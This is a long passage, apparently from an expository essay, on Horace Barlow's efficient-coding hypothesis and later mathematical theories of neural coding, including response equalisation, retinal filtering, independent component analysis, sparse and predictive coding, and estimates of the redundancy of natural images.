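Barlow also thought that recoding would make learning easier. A punished animal has to find out which of its sensations came before the punishment, and with millions of input fibres there are far too many possible patterns to check. After recoding, the number of impulses in a pattern roughly indicates how rare the pattern is. If a rat runs a maze once a day, it should look for the clue to the correct turning among patterns that also occur about once a day. Recoding would make other tasks harder. For example, the brain needs the average light level to control the size of the pupil, and such a code tends to remove that kind of information.

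Barlow's 1961 paper makes three predictions. Neurons should respond less to usual stimuli, the recoding should change when the stimuli's probabilities change, and the outputs may correspond to complex features of the input. Later recordings from the eye, thalamus and cortex have tested all three predictions, but none of these tests was a severe test of this hypothesis in particular. Fatigue would also weaken the response to a frequent stimulus, and a password detector would also respond to complex features. The second prediction is more distinctive, but Barlow admitted that he didn't know how quickly the code should change, so a failure to observe a change could mean that the experiment was too short.

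### Very few active neurons

The cortex has far more neurons than incoming fibres, and the capacity formula implies that adding neurons saves impulses. Suppose a pathway has to carry 100 bits in each time slot with no redundancy. With 100 fibres, half of them have to fire, which takes 50 impulses. With 1,000 fibres, 13 impulses are enough, and with 10,000 fibres, fewer than 9. Fewer impulses are needed because which cells fired conveys more information when there are more cells that could have fired.

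Barlow took this to its limit, "for entertainment only", and imagined that at the highest level a single active neuron might represent everything a person senses at that moment. He defended the idea by comparing it to writing. A skilled writer can evoke a complex scene with about four words a second from a vocabulary of 10,000, which is at most 53 bits per second. One impulse every tenth of a second, from any of a million cells, could convey up to 199 bits per second, and each cell would fire about once a day.

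Even in 1961, Barlow expected redundancy to fall only up to a certain stage of the sensory pathway. Once the brain has a compact description, it must send copies to every part that needs one, and copying increases redundancy. He didn't say where that stage was, so it is hard to count high redundancy in any one part of the cortex as evidence against him.

In 1972 Barlow turned the speculation into a principle. The Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*, an online profile, lists the five "dogmas" of his paper from that year. The second is that the sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as possible with the fewest active neurons. By then he had moved from a single neuron to a small number of "cardinal cells". These are more selective than the cells of a typical distributed code, in which many cells together represent each input, but less selective than a "pontifical" cell, which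 represents a whole scene.

### What Barlow changed his mind about

By 2001, Barlow no longer believed that the brain reduces the redundancy of its representations, and called this "the point on which my own opinion has changed most". He still thought redundancy matters, because an animal learns about the structure of its surroundings from the regularities in its sensations, but he no longer thought the main use of those regularities is compression.

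One reason was that V1 has far more neurons than the optic nerves have fibres. Barlow had hoped to reconcile this with his hypothesis by supposing that most cortical neurons hardly ever fire. Suppose that there are 100 slots in a second and that optic nerve fibres average 5 impulses per second. By the capacity formula, V1's billion or so neurons would then have the same total capacity as the two million fibres from the eyes only if each neuron fired about once in five minutes.

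Estimates of cortical firing rates had gone up instead, as physiologists began recording from unanaesthetised animals. Barlow saw no convincing evidence for a huge reserve of nearly silent neurons, though one remained possible. He concluded that capacity probably increases on the way to the cortex. The cortex cannot have more information about the stimulus than the eyes send it, so redundancy must increase as well.

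This reasoning assumes that every cortical neuron is part of a single channel from the eyes. Many may do other things, such as storing memories or combining signals from elsewhere in the brain, in which case the comparison with the optic nerve would overstate the redundancy of the visual message. But the comparison does rule out the simple idea that each stage of the pathway is narrower than the last.

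### Why compact codes are bad for counting

Barlow's other reason was that a compressed code would be unsuitable for the brain's work. To learn that a certain sound comes before food, an animal has to know how often the two occur together and how often that would happen by chance, so it has to count events or do something equivalent. If a cell fires only for one event, a record of its activity gives the count. In a compact distributed code, no cell fires for only one event. Ten cells can label 1,024 events with different patterns of activity, but each cell is then active in about half of the patterns.

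Interference from other events makes an animal's estimate of how often an event happens less accurate, even when the animal knows the average size of the interference. Suppose a cell fires for an event that happens about 10 times a day and for other events that happen about 90 times a day. The animal can subtract 90 from the cell's total, and its estimate will be right on average. But if the events happen at random, the total of 100 has a standard deviation of 10, so the estimate is 10 give or take 10. If the cell fired only for the event of interest, the estimate would be 10 give or take 3.

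Gardner-Medwin and Barlow (2001), in *The Limits of Counting Accuracy in Distributed Neural Representations*, measured this loss as statistical efficiency, the ratio of the smallest possible variance to the actual variance. In the example, efficiency is 10 per cent, so the animal would need ten times as much experience to reach the same accuracy. They then asked how many different events a network could count at 50 per cent efficiency.

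Their answer depends on how the network stores its counts. In the simpler model, each cell's own output connections change with use, and the number of events is smaller than the number of cells. The network therefore needs about $R$ cells to count $R$ different states reliably, although $\log_2 R$ cells are enough to give each state its own label. For a million states, that means about a million cells instead of 20.

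In the second model, a connection changes when the cells on both sides of it are active together. This network can count between 0.1 and 0.25 events per connection, so a million events would take 4 to 10 million connections. If every cell were connected to every other, 2,000 to 3,200 cells would be enough. That is far fewer than a million, but still over a hundred times the number needed for labelling.

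Barlow and Gardner-Medwin (2000) point out in *Localist representation can improve efficiency for detection and counting* that distributed codes are more versatile than codes that give each event its own cell. An animal can use distributed codes to detect and count events that neither evolution nor its own experience has prepared it for.

The argument shows that accurate counting takes substantial resources, but not that animals count accurately. Dasgupta, Hattori and Navlakha (2022), in *A neural theory for counting memories*, describe a two-layer circuit that tracks frequencies with a count sketch, a method computer scientists use to estimate how often items occur in a data stream. One version of the circuit records only whether a stimulus has occurred once, twice, three times or many times, which may be all that an animal needs. Barlow also listed novelty detection as a task that requires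 estimates of probability, but recognising something as familiar takes only a yes or a no. Brown, in *The restricted influence of sparseness of coding on the capacity of familiarity discrimination networks*, notes that model networks for this task can handle many times more stimuli than networks that have to recall what they stored.

The criticism also applies less to the 1961 paper than Barlow suggested in 2001, when he wrote that redundancy reduction typically leads to codes in which many neurons are active at once. That is true of compression into as few neurons as possible, but the 1961 rule saves impulses, which leads to codes with little activity and therefore little overlap between patterns. The counting argument refutes the version of the hypothesis that minimizes the number of neurons.

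### Making hidden redundancy explicit

Barlow replaced the aim of removing redundancy with the aim of displaying it in the code. He thought manifest redundancy does little harm because it is easy to discover, but hidden redundancy, the dependence between neurons, is dangerous.

The two-fibre recoder shows why. A fires in 0.19 of the slots and B in 0.08. An animal that kept only these two figures and assumed independence would expect A and B to fire together in 0.015 of the slots, but they do so in 0.07, nearly five times as often. After recoding, X fires in 0.13 of the slots and Y in 0.08. The same assumption predicts that they will fire together in 0.0104 of the slots, close to the true figure of 0.01, so the animal can work out the frequency of any combination by multiplying.

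Barlow wrote in 2001 that it may be better to regard the economy of impulses as a way of converting redundancy than as a way of reducing it. If each fibre counts as able to carry a full bit per slot, however rarely it fires, the recoder does exactly this:

| Bits per time slot | A and B | X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.960 | 0.960 |
| Hidden redundancy | 0.144 | 0.000 |
| Manifest redundancy | 0.896 | 1.040 |
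| Total capacity | 2.000 | 2.000 |

Recoding leaves the total redundancy at 52 per cent, whereas by the 1961 definition redundancy falls from 16 per cent to 1 per cent. Much of Barlow's revision therefore describes the same code in different terms.

But saving impulses does not always remove hidden redundancy. X and Y are nearly independent in the example because of the probabilities used. If the four inputs had probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0, in the same order, the code with the fewest impulses would never make X and Y fire together. Activity in one would then reveal that the other was silent, and the two would still share 0.19 bits of information. Using few impulses and making the elements independent are therefore different goals, and in 2001 Barlow wanted both.

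He also gave a new account of what all this is for. An animal has to act on hypotheses about its surroundings, such as that a predator is near, and Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis $H$ after the sensory data $D$:

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

To use the rule, the brain needs to know how likely the present data would be if the hypothesis were true. It can only learn this from regularities in earlier sensations or inherit it from ancestors whose survival depended on the same regularities. Barlow proposed that neuroscientists treat neural activity as an estimate of how probable various hypotheses are, rather than as a transformed copy of the stimulus.

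### Predictions that could fail

Barlow hypothesized in 1961 that a relay's output is less redundant than its input, but he later came to think that the cortex is a counterexample. The revised idea is harder to test because it combines several aims that can conflict.

The clearest prediction is that when an animal sees its natural surroundings, neurons at later stages of the pathway should be more independent of each other than neurons at earlier stages. Physiologists can measure this, at least for small groups of neurons, and their measurements could prove the prediction wrong. But Barlow weakened it by writing that dependences should be either absent or "easily obtained", without saying what would count as easy.

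Barlow also doubted whether Shannon's measure of redundancy was the right one. If two neurons tend not to fire together, their patterns overlap less and counting becomes more accurate, but their dependence increases redundancy by Shannon's definition. Barlow suggested that the brain may need to reduce overlap instead. One testable consequence is that when an animal learns to treat two stimuli differently, fewer neurons should respond to both. Gardner-Medwin and Barlow add that rare but important events should activate more cells than common or unimportant ones. An experimenter would have to choose whether to test for independence or reduced overlap before collecting the data, since otherwise almost any correlation could count as support for one or the other.

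Low activity in the cortex would be weak evidence for the revised idea, because impulses use a lot of energy and an animal that was only saving energy would also keep its neurons quiet. Barlow acknowledged that saving energy was a separate reason to use few impulses.

Testing the proposal that neurons signal probabilities requires specifying the hypothesis and the calculation. Barlow did this in 1969 for retinal cells that respond to an increase in light. He assumed that such a cell is used to a certain average number of photons and then receives a new number. He calculated the probability $p$ of the new number if the average had not changed, and took $-\log p$ as the strength of the evidence for a real increase. When the average is 10 photons, the chance of receiving at least a fifth more is about 0.30. When it is 100, the chance is about 0.03, and when it is 1,000, it is less than one in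 a billion. The same proportional increase is therefore much stronger evidence in bright light, so the cell's response should rise more steeply there.

The responses of cat retinal cells rose more steeply at higher light levels, as the calculation required. But they levelled off at about 100 impulses per second, while the calculated curves kept rising. Barlow claimed only "some similarities and some differences".

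According to the Bayesian proposal, neurons represent the probabilities of hypotheses and share information with each other to work them out, so redundancy should rise as an animal masters a task. If learning instead makes the neural code more efficient in the classic sense, redundancy should fall. *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex* (2026) reports that it rose, because individual neurons came to share more of the information about the task. The neurons' total task information also increased, which could by itself account for some of the rise. The result does not directly contradict Barlow's aim of independent neurons, because it concerns redundancy in a single task, whereas his hidden redundancy covers everything the animal normally sees. But it suggests that neurons that estimate probabilities together may have to be less independent.

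## Mathematical derivations of what an efficient code should look like

Barlow's 1961 paper gave a rule for choosing a code but did not explain how neurons could find one. Later theorists turned the hypothesis into optimisation problems. They described the signals and the neurons' limits mathematically, then calculated the best code. The solutions are response curves and filters that physiologists can compare with those measured in real cells.

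### One neuron with a limited range

Suppose a neuron signals one quantity $x$, such as the contrast between a point and its surroundings, with a response $y$ between 0 and 1. Other cells can distinguish only a fixed number of response levels, and there is no other noise. The information the response carries about $x$ equals the response's entropy, which is greatest when the neuron uses all the levels equally often. With four levels spread evenly over the range of contrasts, the two middle levels might each occur 45 per cent of the time and the two outer levels 5 per cent each, giving 1.47 bits. Moving the boundaries so that each level covers a quarter of the stimuli raises this to 2 bits.

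With many levels, the best response becomes a smooth rising curve $y = g(x)$. Stimuli in a narrow range $dx$ produce responses in a range $dy$, so $p(y)\,dy = p(x)\,dx$. All responses are equally likely if $p(y) = 1$, which makes the slope of the curve equal to $p(x)$:

$$g(x) = \int_{-\infty}^{x} p(x')\,dx'$$

A neuron's most efficient response curve matches the cumulative distribution of the stimulus, a prediction known as response equalisation. A contrast that exceeds 90 per cent of those the animal meets should produce 90 per cent of the maximum response. The neuron is therefore most sensitive to changes among common stimuli and hardly distinguishes between rare ones. Simon Laughlin tested this prediction on cells in the fly's eye in 1981.

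Maximising information ignores how large a mistake is. Suppose instead that a mistake costs the animal the $r$-th power of its size. The stimuli that share a response level near $x$ span a width proportional to $1/g'(x)$, where $g'$ is the slope, so the average cost is proportional to $\int p(x)\,g'(x)^{-r}\,dx$. Minimising this within a fixed response range gives

$$g'(x) \propto p(x)^{1/(1+r)}$$

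As $r$ approaches zero, this becomes the cumulative curve again. If one contrast is eight times as common as another, the neuron should be eight times as sensitive around it in this limit, four times with $r = 1/2$, and twice with $r = 2$, the usual squared error. The neuron should keep more of its range for rare stimuli when large mistakes are penalized more heavily.

Response equalisation removes only what Barlow called manifest redundancy, which in written English is the unequal use of letters. Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, estimates that this wastes about 15 per cent of capacity, while hidden redundancy, the dependence between letters, wastes about 55 per cent. Making signals independent is the harder problem, because once they are independent, each neuron can equalise its own response.

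### Two correlated signals in bright and dim light

Take two neighbouring receptors whose signals, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are Gaussian with variance 1 and correlation 0.9. They share $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 - 0.9^2)$, or about 1.2 bits. Now replace them with their sum and their difference:

$$s = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad d = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The sum has a variance of 1.9 and the difference has a variance of 0.1. The sum and difference are uncorrelated and, because the signals are Gaussian, independent. No information is lost, since adding and subtracting again gives back $x_1$ and $x_2$.

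If there were no noise, the code could simply amplify $d$ until it varied as much as $s$. Engineers call this whitening, because the result has equal power in every channel, as white light has across the spectrum. But real receptors are noisy, and amplifying $d$ amplifies its noise too. If each receptor has independent noise of variance $N$, the sum and the difference each have noise of variance $N$ as well. A Gaussian channel with signal variance $S$ carries $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + S/N)$ bits:

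| Noise variance | Sum (bits) | Difference (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (bright light) | 2.16 | 0.50 |
| 1 (dim light) | 0.77 | 0.07 |

Noise is relatively larger in dim light because random variation in the number of photons arriving is larger in proportion to the average. The difference carries 19 per cent of the information in the first case and 8 per cent in the second.

How much to amplify each channel depends on what the output fibres can carry. Suppose each of two fibres adds its own noise of variance 1, and the receptor signals they carry, including receptor noise, can have a total variance of at most 2.5. In bright light, the most informative code multiplies the sum by 1.01 and the difference by 1.50. In dim light, it multiplies the sum by 0.93 and the difference by zero.

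Converting these channels back into two neurons, one for each receptor, gives the output of each cell. In bright light, the first neuron's output is $1.25x_1 - 0.24x_2$. It is excited by its own receptor and inhibited by its neighbour's, like a ganglion cell with a centre and a surround. In dim light, its output is $0.46x_1 + 0.46x_2$, which is an average. The second neuron sends the same average, and the repetition helps because the two fibres have independent noise.

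In this small example, the best code carries only a little more information than a code that amplifies both channels equally. It carries 0.856 bits compared with 0.848 in bright light, and 0.455 bits compared with 0.423 in dim light.

Atick and Redlich (1990), in *Towards a Theory of Early Visual Processing*, did this kind of calculation for the retina. Without noise, their theory is equivalent to Barlow's redundancy reduction, but with noise it leads to very different codes. For a whole array of receptors, spatial frequencies, which are patterns of light and dark stripes from coarse to fine, replace the sum and the difference. In natural images, the signal power $R$ at frequency $f$ falls roughly as $1/f^2$, so whitening requires amplification proportional to $f$. The noise has about the same power at every frequency, so whitening the finest stripes would mostly amplify noise.

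Atick gives a simplified version in which the retina first suppresses noise and then whitens what is left. The first filter, $M$, combines the blur of the eye's optics with a factor proportional to $\sqrt{R/(R+N)}$, which lets through the frequencies at which signal outweighs noise. With $N_0$ for the power of any noise added later, the complete filter is

$$K(f) = \frac{M(f)}{\sqrt{M(f)^2\,[R(f) + N] + N_0}}$$

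For coarse stripes, the signal is much stronger than either noise, so $M$ cancels and $K$ is close to $1/\sqrt{R}$, which rises with frequency. For fine stripes, the later noise dominates and $K$ falls with $M$. $K$ therefore peaks at the frequencies in between, which gives the filter a centre and an opposing surround. As the light fades, the peak moves towards coarser stripes until the filter only averages.

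Atick and Redlich (1992), in *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?*, derived how contrast sensitivity should change with the average light level. For coarse stripes, the faintest visible contrast should hardly depend on the light level. For fine stripes, sensitivity should grow with the square root of the light level, so a hundred times more light should make the eye ten times as sensitive. Atick compared the predicted curves with human measurements from 1967 and found good agreement. He called the result "a parameter-free prediction", which slightly overstates it, because the formula contains several constants, including two for the optics. However, none of them changes with the light level. He also acknowledged not knowing what principle determines the first filter.

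The same reasoning applies to colour. The cones that respond best to red light and those that respond best to green have overlapping sensitivities, so their signals are correlated, and the retina can again send a sum and a difference. In the macaque, the two sensitivity peaks are only about 30 nanometres apart, so the difference signal is weak and noisy. The retina should therefore average it over a larger area, giving up spatial detail to preserve colour. In the goldfish, the peaks are about 90 nanometres apart, and the sum and difference signals are about equally reliable. Atick used this contrast to explain why primates and shallow-water fish have different kinds of colour-sensitive ganglion cells. He had no measurements of the correlations between colours in nature and represented them by a single assumed number.

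### Independent component analysis

Decorrelation alone does not determine the code. If two signals are uncorrelated and have equal variance, any rotation of them is also uncorrelated. Atick and Redlich narrowed the choice by requiring each ganglion cell to draw on a small area and all cells to have the same receptive field. Such a rotation does not change the redundancy of Gaussian signals, but it can change the redundancy of images, which are not Gaussian.

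Let $a$ and $b$ be independent signals, each equal to 0 with probability 0.8 and to $+1$ or $-1$ with probability 0.1 each. Their sum and difference are uncorrelated but dependent, since the difference must be 0 if the sum is 2. The entropies of $a$ and $b$ add up to 1.84 bits, while those of the sum and difference add up to 2.75. The excess of 0.91 bits is information that the sum and difference share. Both pairs are uncorrelated, so correlations alone cannot show which pair is better.

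Independent component analysis finds the better pair. For a list of pixel values $x$, it looks for a matrix $W$ of filters whose outputs $y = Wx$ are as independent as possible, with as many outputs as pixels. It minimises

$$J(W) = \sum_i H(y_i) - \log|\det W|$$

The second term stops the method from reducing the entropies just by shrinking the outputs. Atick had set essentially the same goal for the retina, but he assumed Gaussian images. Independent component analysis usually assumes that each output has a distribution $q$ with a sharp peak at zero and long tails, so the output is nearly always small and occasionally large.

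Learning starts from arbitrary filters. At each step, the algorithm computes the outputs for a batch of image patches and changes the filters by

$$\Delta W = \eta\left(I - \langle \varphi(y)\,y^{T}\rangle\right)W, \qquad \varphi(y) = -\frac{d}{dy}\ln q(y)$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size, $I$ is the identity matrix, and the angle brackets denote an average over the batch. The filters stop changing when the average of $\varphi(y_i)\,y_j$ is zero for every pair of different outputs. If $q$ were Gaussian, $\varphi(y)$ would be proportional to $y$, and the condition would be ordinary decorrelation. If $q$ has a sharp peak and exponential tails, $\varphi(y)$ is proportional to the sign of $y$, so the condition involves more than correlations.

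In 1997, Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski applied the method to small patches of natural images. Most of the filters it learned responded to a short edge with a particular position and orientation, much like the "simple" cells of the primary visual cortex. Whitening does not require such filters, so their orientation comes from structure that correlations miss. The outputs still depended somewhat on each other, since no linear filters can make the parts of an image completely independent. Researchers have therefore had to measure how much these filters gain on real images. The basic method also has only one output per input, which fits the cortex poorly.

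### Sparse coding

Bruno Olshausen and David Field had obtained similar filters in 1996 by asking for a code with little activity. They modelled an image patch as a sum of features, $x \approx Dz$, where each column of $D$ is a feature and $z$ lists how active each one is. There can be more features than pixels. In the form that Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert (2026), in *Binary Sparse Codes*, give, the method minimises

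$$E = \lVert x - Dz\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term measures the error in reconstructing the patch from the features, and the second penalizes activity with weight $\lambda$. Learning alternates between finding the activities and improving the features.

With the features fixed, one common procedure repeatedly compares the patch $x$ with its reconstruction $Dz$. Each round adds $\eta D^{T}(x - Dz)$ to the activities, which strengthens features that match what the reconstruction still lacks. It then moves every activity towards zero by $\eta\lambda/2$, setting to zero any that would change sign. After many rounds, only a few features remain active.

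With the activities fixed, the features change by

$$\Delta D = \eta'\,\langle (x - Dz)\,z^{T}\rangle$$

where $\eta'$ is another small step size. Each active feature therefore becomes more like the part of the patch that the reconstruction missed. The algorithm then rescales every feature to a fixed length. Otherwise, the features would grow and the activities shrink, lowering the charge without making the code any sparser.

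For example, suppose an image has two pixels and the code has three features of length 1: the first pixel alone, the second alone, and both equally. If both pixels have a value of 1, three separate filters would all respond, with strengths of 1, 1 and 1.41. Sparse coding can reconstruct the image from either the first two features, with a total activity of 2, or the third alone, with an activity of 1.41. With a small penalty on total activity, only the third feature is active. A feature's activity therefore depends on how well the other features can represent the image, so the activities are not a linear function of the image, even though the reconstruction is a linear function of the activities.

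Trained on natural images, the method learns features that resemble short edges and bars, each with its own position, orientation and width. They look much like the filters from independent component analysis because the two methods make related assumptions. *Principles of perceptual representation* notes that minimising $E$ amounts to finding the most probable set of causes for an image, if the causes are independent and each is usually close to zero. *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* (2021) adds that such an assumption promotes independence in the output. Independence is not guaranteed, because two features that usually appear together in images will still have related activities.

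### Why costly impulses favour sparse codes

Olshausen and Field's charge for activity can also stand for energy. Barlow's capacity formula gives $h(p)$ bits for a time slot that contains an impulse with probability $p$. Suppose an impulse costs one unit of energy and merely keeping the cell alive for one slot costs $b$ units. The information per unit of energy is then

$$\frac{h(p)}{b + p}$$

If $b$ is one tenth, the best value of $p$ is about 0.16, which gives 2.44 bits per unit of energy, compared with 1.67 for a cell that fires in half its slots. If $b$ is one hundredth, the best value is about 0.03. Sparse codes are therefore more efficient when an impulse uses much more energy than resting, but a cell that almost never fires wastes the energy that keeps it alive.

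Ramos and colleagues cite estimates that sending one bit with impulses uses between a million and ten million molecules of ATP, the cell's energy supply, compared with about ten thousand at a chemical synapse. One energy budget for the cortex allows at most about 15 per cent of neurons to be active at once, while a stricter one allows well under 1 per cent. Energy is a good reason to expect sparse activity, but these estimates don't determine how sparse it should be. Memory may be another reason. Ramos and colleagues also discuss a simple network that stores associations between patterns, which holds the most when about $\log_2 n$ of its $n$ units are active, or about 20 units in a million.

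The energy that impulses use may also explain why the retina has separate ON cells, which signal increases in light, and OFF cells, which signal decreases. Suppose a signal $x$ is equally likely to take any value between $-1$ and $1$. A single cell cannot fire at a negative rate, so it must fire at $1 + x$, which averages 1. If two cells each signal one direction and are otherwise silent, their combined rate averages only 0.5. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) shows that splitting a variable between two cells is best for dense codes like the retina's, but not for sparse codes like those of the cortex.

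### Coding for the future

All the codes so far describe what the animal is sensing or has just sensed. But an animal chasing a fly needs to know where the fly is going. *Efficient representation as a design principle for neural coding and computation* (2007) argues that data without predictive power is useless, so separating predictive from non-predictive bits is an essential task. As an optimisation problem, this means finding the response $r$ that maximises

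$$I(r;\text{future input}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad I(r;\text{past input}) \leq C$$

Coding for prediction can require nearly the opposite of redundancy reduction. Consider a signal with variance 1 in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus an unpredictable part. To remove redundancy, a neuron would send only the unpredictable part, and a receiver that remembered every earlier message could rebuild the current value. But a receiver that had to act on the latest response alone would get only 0.12 bits about the next value, compared with 1.2 bits if the neuron had sent the signal's current value. *Predictive information in a sensory population* (2013) makes this point about immediate access, and treats coding for prediction as a very different principle from sending only surprises.

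Chalk, Marre and Tkačik (2018), in *Toward a unified theory of efficient, predictive, and sparse coding*, put both goals in one framework. Its settings include how much information the neurons can carry and which past or future moment their activity should describe. The best code for describing the past always decorrelates its input when noise is low. The best code for describing the future may decorrelate its input or make it more correlated, depending on the statistics of the stimulus. In the example above, the best code keeps the correlation. If the signal had momentum, as a swinging branch does, the best forecast would also use the signal's recent change, so the neuron would have to subtract earlier input from later input.

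The sparseness of an efficient code also depends on its goal. According to *Principles of perceptual representation*, the framework of Chalk and colleagues gives sparse, highly selective neurons when the task is to reconstruct past stimuli, but less selective neurons that encode stimuli jointly when the task is to predict future ones. Predictions must be made quickly, and a neuron that responds to only a small part of the possible stimuli often can't contribute in time. A population that is not sparse could therefore still be efficient for a purpose other than reconstruction.

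### The four choices and the charge of flexibility

Virgili and Marre point out that every theory of efficient coding has to specify the statistics of the stimulus, the form of the encoder, an objective and the constraints. The theories above differ in all four:

| Theory | Stimulus statistics | Encoder | Objective | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response equalisation | Distribution of one quantity | Any rising curve | Most information | Limited response range |
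| Atick's retinal filter | Gaussian, with correlations | Linear, same for all cells | Decorrelation after noise suppression | Local receptive fields |
| Independent component analysis | Non-Gaussian | Linear, one output per input | Independent outputs | Input recoverable |
| Sparse coding | Sums of a few features | Non-linear | Accurate reconstruction | Charge for activity |
| Predictive coding of the future | Sequences in time | Varies | Most information about the future | Limited information about the past |

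Critics can fairly object that a theorist who chooses all four after seeing the data can make almost any code look optimal. *Bayesian efficient coding* (Park and Pillow, 2026) shows how much depends on the objective alone. If the two receptor signals again have a correlation of 0.9, and the only noise is a very small amount added independently to each output, the outputs should be uncorrelated to maximise information. By Park and Pillow's formula, their correlation should be 0.63 to minimise squared error, and 0.75 under a still heavier penalty for large errors. An experimenter who found any of these three values could therefore call the code efficient.

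There is also no general reason to prefer Shannon information as the objective. Park and Pillow compare two students answering questions with four possible answers. The first can always rule out two answers but can't tell which of the other two is right, and so has 1 bit of information per question. The second picks the right answer 80 per cent of the time but, when wrong, has no idea which of the other answers is right, and so has 0.96 bits. The first student has slightly more information but gets only half the questions right.

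Different objectives can also predict the same code. *Principles of perceptual representation* reports that the cumulative response curve maximises information and also maximises the reward for telling two stimuli apart, if every correct answer earns the same reward. A neuron with that curve would therefore fit the hypothesis, but it would not show that evolution had favoured information itself.

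Theorists can add constraints just as easily. *Temporal smoothness constraints on efficient neurobiological codes imply temporal specialization* (2026) penalises activity that varies over time, which most earlier models that penalised energy use did not. This constraint may well be real, but each addition gives theorists another way to fit an awkward result. Park and Pillow admit that current observations probably cannot settle all the choices, and that several combinations may make the same code look optimal. When they fitted their theory to a motion-sensitive neuron in the fly, the best exponent for the error penalty was 5.75 under one assumed distribution of stimuli and 8.5 under another. They present these numbers as descriptions of the recording and do not claim to have discovered what the fly minimises.

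Defenders can reply that some predictions left little room for adjustment. Response equalisation predicts the whole curve from the measured stimuli, with no constants to fit. Data could therefore contradict it, and Park and Pillow argue that Laughlin's fly data do, because they fit the curve for $r = 1/2$ better. They chose that exponent because it fitted, but they report that Schaffner and colleagues later derived it from a different problem, in which an animal repeatedly chooses between two options and tries to maximise its reward.

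The theory's account of how the retina's filter changes with the light level is also hard to dismiss as curve-fitting, because its constants stay the same as the light changes. But the measurements were more than twenty years old when Atick and Redlich published the theory, so they already knew what it had to explain. A prediction about how the retina arranges its cells is better evidence in this respect, because it came before the recordings that tested it. ON cells and OFF cells each cover the retina in a fairly regular grid. Calculations showed that the two grids should be offset, with the centres of ON and OFF cells further apart than they would be by chance, and researchers then confirmed this in recordings from rats and primates.

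Critics are therefore right that the general claim that neurons code efficiently is too flexible, since it rules out almost nothing until someone makes the four choices. The criticism is much weaker against a particular theory whose choices come from measurements of the stimuli, the noise and the anatomy, and which then predicts something that was not used to make them. Most of the successes involve fairly simple, nearly linear models. Virgili and Marre warn that more realistic encoders have many more parameters, so optimising them may give several solutions, none of which need match the real retina.

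Virgili and Marre note that theorists have struggled to explain the diversity of ganglion cells with efficient coding; mice have at least 32 types. They suggest considering information relevant to a task, such as locating a cricket that a mouse is hunting, instead of information in general. This gives theorists even more objectives to choose from, but experimenters can check the choice independently by silencing one type of cell and seeing whether the mouse gets worse at catching crickets.

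## Measurements of how redundant natural images and sounds are

All of these theories need a description of the signals an animal receives. In *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, Field (1987) analysed six black-and-white photographs from England and Greece without buildings, roads or other artificial objects. He digitised each one at 256 by 256 pixels and measured its power at each spatial frequency. In all six, power fell roughly as $1/f^2$, so stripes half as wide had about a quarter of the power. A picture made of independent random pixels has equal power at every frequency. The steep fall in natural images corresponds to the correlation between neighbouring points.

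Field expected this fall because scenes have similar statistics at any viewing distance. Stepping back from a scene makes every pattern in it finer, which moves its power to higher frequencies. In a two-dimensional image the number of patterns near frequency $f$ grows with $2\pi f$, so the power between $f$ and $2f$ is

$$\int_f^{2f} \frac{k}{f'^2}\, 2\pi f'\, df' = 2\pi k \ln 2$$

This is the same for every $f$, so changing the distance doesn't change the balance between coarse and fine detail. Ruderman (1994) confirmed the scaling in other images. Field listed the night sky and a field of grass as likely exceptions and warned that his six photographs might be a biased sample.

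The spectrum shows that natural images are redundant, but not by how much, because it captures only correlations.

### Guessing missing pixels

In the same year, Daniel Kersten measured redundancy with a guessing game like Attneave's ink bottle game, but using real photographs. For *Predictability and redundancy of natural images* (1987), he had people guess the grey level of each missing pixel until they were right. The eight pictures were 128 by 128 pixels, with 16 possible grey levels.

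A second person who guessed in exactly the same way could rebuild the picture from the number of guesses made at each pixel, so the entropy of these numbers is an upper limit on the information in the pixels. If people need one guess for 60 per cent of pixels, two for 20 per cent, three for 10 per cent, and four and five for 5 per cent each, the entropy is 1.67 bits per pixel. A pixel with sixteen grey levels can carry 4 bits, so redundancy is at least 58 per cent.

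Kersten's estimates of redundancy ranged from 46 per cent for a picture of foliage to 74 per cent for a face, and Barlow later summarised them as "around 50–75%". When the pictures were almost complete, a simple rule that predicted each pixel from its nearest neighbours did as well as the human observers. The observers were therefore probably relying mostly on local similarity rather than on knowledge of what faces or trees look like.

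Barlow thought the true figure was even higher, because image compression can reach ratios of 10 to 1 or more. A ratio of 10 to 1 would mean 90 per cent redundancy if the compression were reversible. But ratios that high usually come from methods such as JPEG, which discard detail that viewers are unlikely to notice and so are partly selective coding by Barlow's distinction. Reversible methods, which restore every pixel exactly, typically shrink an ordinary photograph by a factor of about two, which implies about 50 per cent redundancy.

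### Why the estimates differ

Redundancy is a fraction of an image's capacity, which depends on how finely the camera records the image. Atick counts 8 bits per pixel for a screen with 256 grey levels, twice the capacity of Kersten's pictures. Petrov and Zhaoping (2003), in *Local correlations, information redundancy, and the sufficient pixel depth in natural images*, found that the information shared by neighbouring pixels stops growing once each pixel is recorded with about 6 bits. Finer grey levels add detail that cannot be predicted from neighbouring pixels. If regularities save 3 bits per pixel at this depth, the redundancy of the same scene is 50 per cent in a 6-bit image, 37.5 per cent in an 8-bit image and 25 per cent in a 12-bit image.

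Estimates also depend on how many surrounding pixels are used to predict each pixel. Using too few misses some of the dependence between pixels, but using all the others can count it twice. If two pixels are always identical, each predicts the other perfectly, which suggests 100 per cent redundancy. The pair still carries one pixel's worth of information, so the true figure is 50 per cent.

Petrov and Zhaoping found that dependence between pairs of pixels made images 50 per cent redundant, and that triplets added only 4 per cent, which suggests that correlations account for nearly all the redundancy. But Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, object that these estimates came from very small neighbourhoods, while many regularities in images appear only across larger areas. They cite Chandler and Field, who estimated entropy from how closely each image patch resembles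 its best match in a large collection. Chandler and Field compared natural images with random noise that had the same spectrum, and found more dependence beyond correlations than in the correlations themselves. Eichhorn and colleagues are also cautious about this result, and regard the total redundancy of natural images as unknown.

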